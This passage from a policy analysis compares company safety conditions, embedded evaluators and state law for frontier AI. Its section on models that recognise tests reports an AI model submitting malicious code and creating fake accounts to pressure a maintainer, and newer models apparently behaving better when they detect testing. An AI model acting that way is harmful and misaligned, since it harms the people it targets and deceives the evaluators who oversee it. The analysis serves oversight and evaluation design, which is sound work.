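Developers' own conditions go further than the state laws and change more quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A regulator using staged permits might require a similar split, giving vetted users access to a capability before the public.

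The difference is that Anthropic decides who qualifies, and rejected applicants cannot appeal to a public body. The arrangement also depends on Fable's safeguards continuing to work, because the model still has the restricted abilities.

Company safety policies also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. In August, OpenAI said that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work with the model until it had better security controls. OpenAI imposed this operational restriction on itself before release, when state law gives officials no power to intervene.

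Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI speeding up the development of more AI, which is met if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Counting expectations is sensible, because waiting to observe a dangerous speed-up would mean acting after it had begun, but expectations are harder for outsiders to check. The filing gives the statement some legal weight, since investors can sue over false claims in it.

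Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

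Like bank examiners, METR's staff can see a great deal, but their only way to force a change is to publish. Bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change its conduct.

| Company condition | Similar permit condition | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos for approved organisations, Fable for everyone | Limit on who may use a system | Anthropic | Anthropic, or a state if the company's legal framework promises it |
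| Safeguards tied to capability thresholds | Trigger for tighter conditions | The developer | A state attorney general, by a fine, if the promise is in that framework |
| OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra | Operational restriction | OpenAI | OpenAI, or a state on the same terms |
| Evaluators inside the company | Inspection and reporting duty | The company and the evaluator | Either party under their agreement, and no regulator |

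### Evidence with the key parts removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is a good test of what inside access can achieve. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

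METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is a point in favour of the arrangement, because it shows that an evaluator was willing to publicly contradict a company it depends on for access. Nobody was in a position to contradict Cruise when it gave its account to the DMV.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. This is a serious reason, because a recipe for faster AI research could spread the danger the assessment was meant to measure. Still, readers can see METR's conclusion but not the strongest evidence for it, so they have to trust METR.

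A regulator could avoid this by reading the full version in confidence, but SB 53 gives no official a routine right to do so. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require developers to publish assessments by outside groups such as METR, so these rules don't cover them.

### Models that recognise a test

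In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) in October, said no harm had resulted. Anthropic described the behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty".

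The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, even though it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. A regulator who relied on the model's answers about right and wrong would have learned little about how it behaved. The event also seems to fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

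Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but more often said that they were being tested. The lower attack rate may be a real improvement, or it may be partly because the models recognised the test.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises no tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 1%, and the regulator would see a fivefold improvement that had not occurred.

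A test result with no failures is also weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. By the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without a failure put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 80% of those attempts as tests, only 600 are informative about its behaviour outside tests, and the bound rises to 0.5%. In practice the problem is worse, because nobody knows the exact share and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

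Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars on the road. An AI model may also come to behave differently in tests, even without anyone intending it. So a regulator of frontier AI would need records of how models behave in ordinary work, and should be slow to relax a condition because of test scores alone.

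### The four questions

1. **How fast does the regime act on new evidence?** Companies can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra, but they also decide when the evidence is strong enough. New York's 72 hours will be quicker than California's 15 days, though neither deadline leads to an order about the model. The Commission can issue one, but first has to build a case.

2. **How finely can it adjust?** A developer can block one ability for one group of users and leave everything else running, which is finer control than any transport regulator has. A state attorney general can only sue for a penalty. The European powers fall between the two, since the Commission can require a specific safeguard before it resorts to withdrawing a model.

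3. **Who holds the evidence?** The developer does, and it also writes the summaries that officials receive. Embedded evaluators now see far more than the states do, under agreements that the companies helped to write. For the Hugging Face attack, the outside account stops where OpenAI set its limits.

4. **Does it loosen as well as tighten?** Loosening is the easy part. A company can relax its own policy without asking anyone, and in California it has to explain the change only afterwards. Competition pushes in the same direction, because a safeguard that annoys customers costs money straight away. Vehicle permits have the opposite problem, with conditions that can outlast the reason for them.
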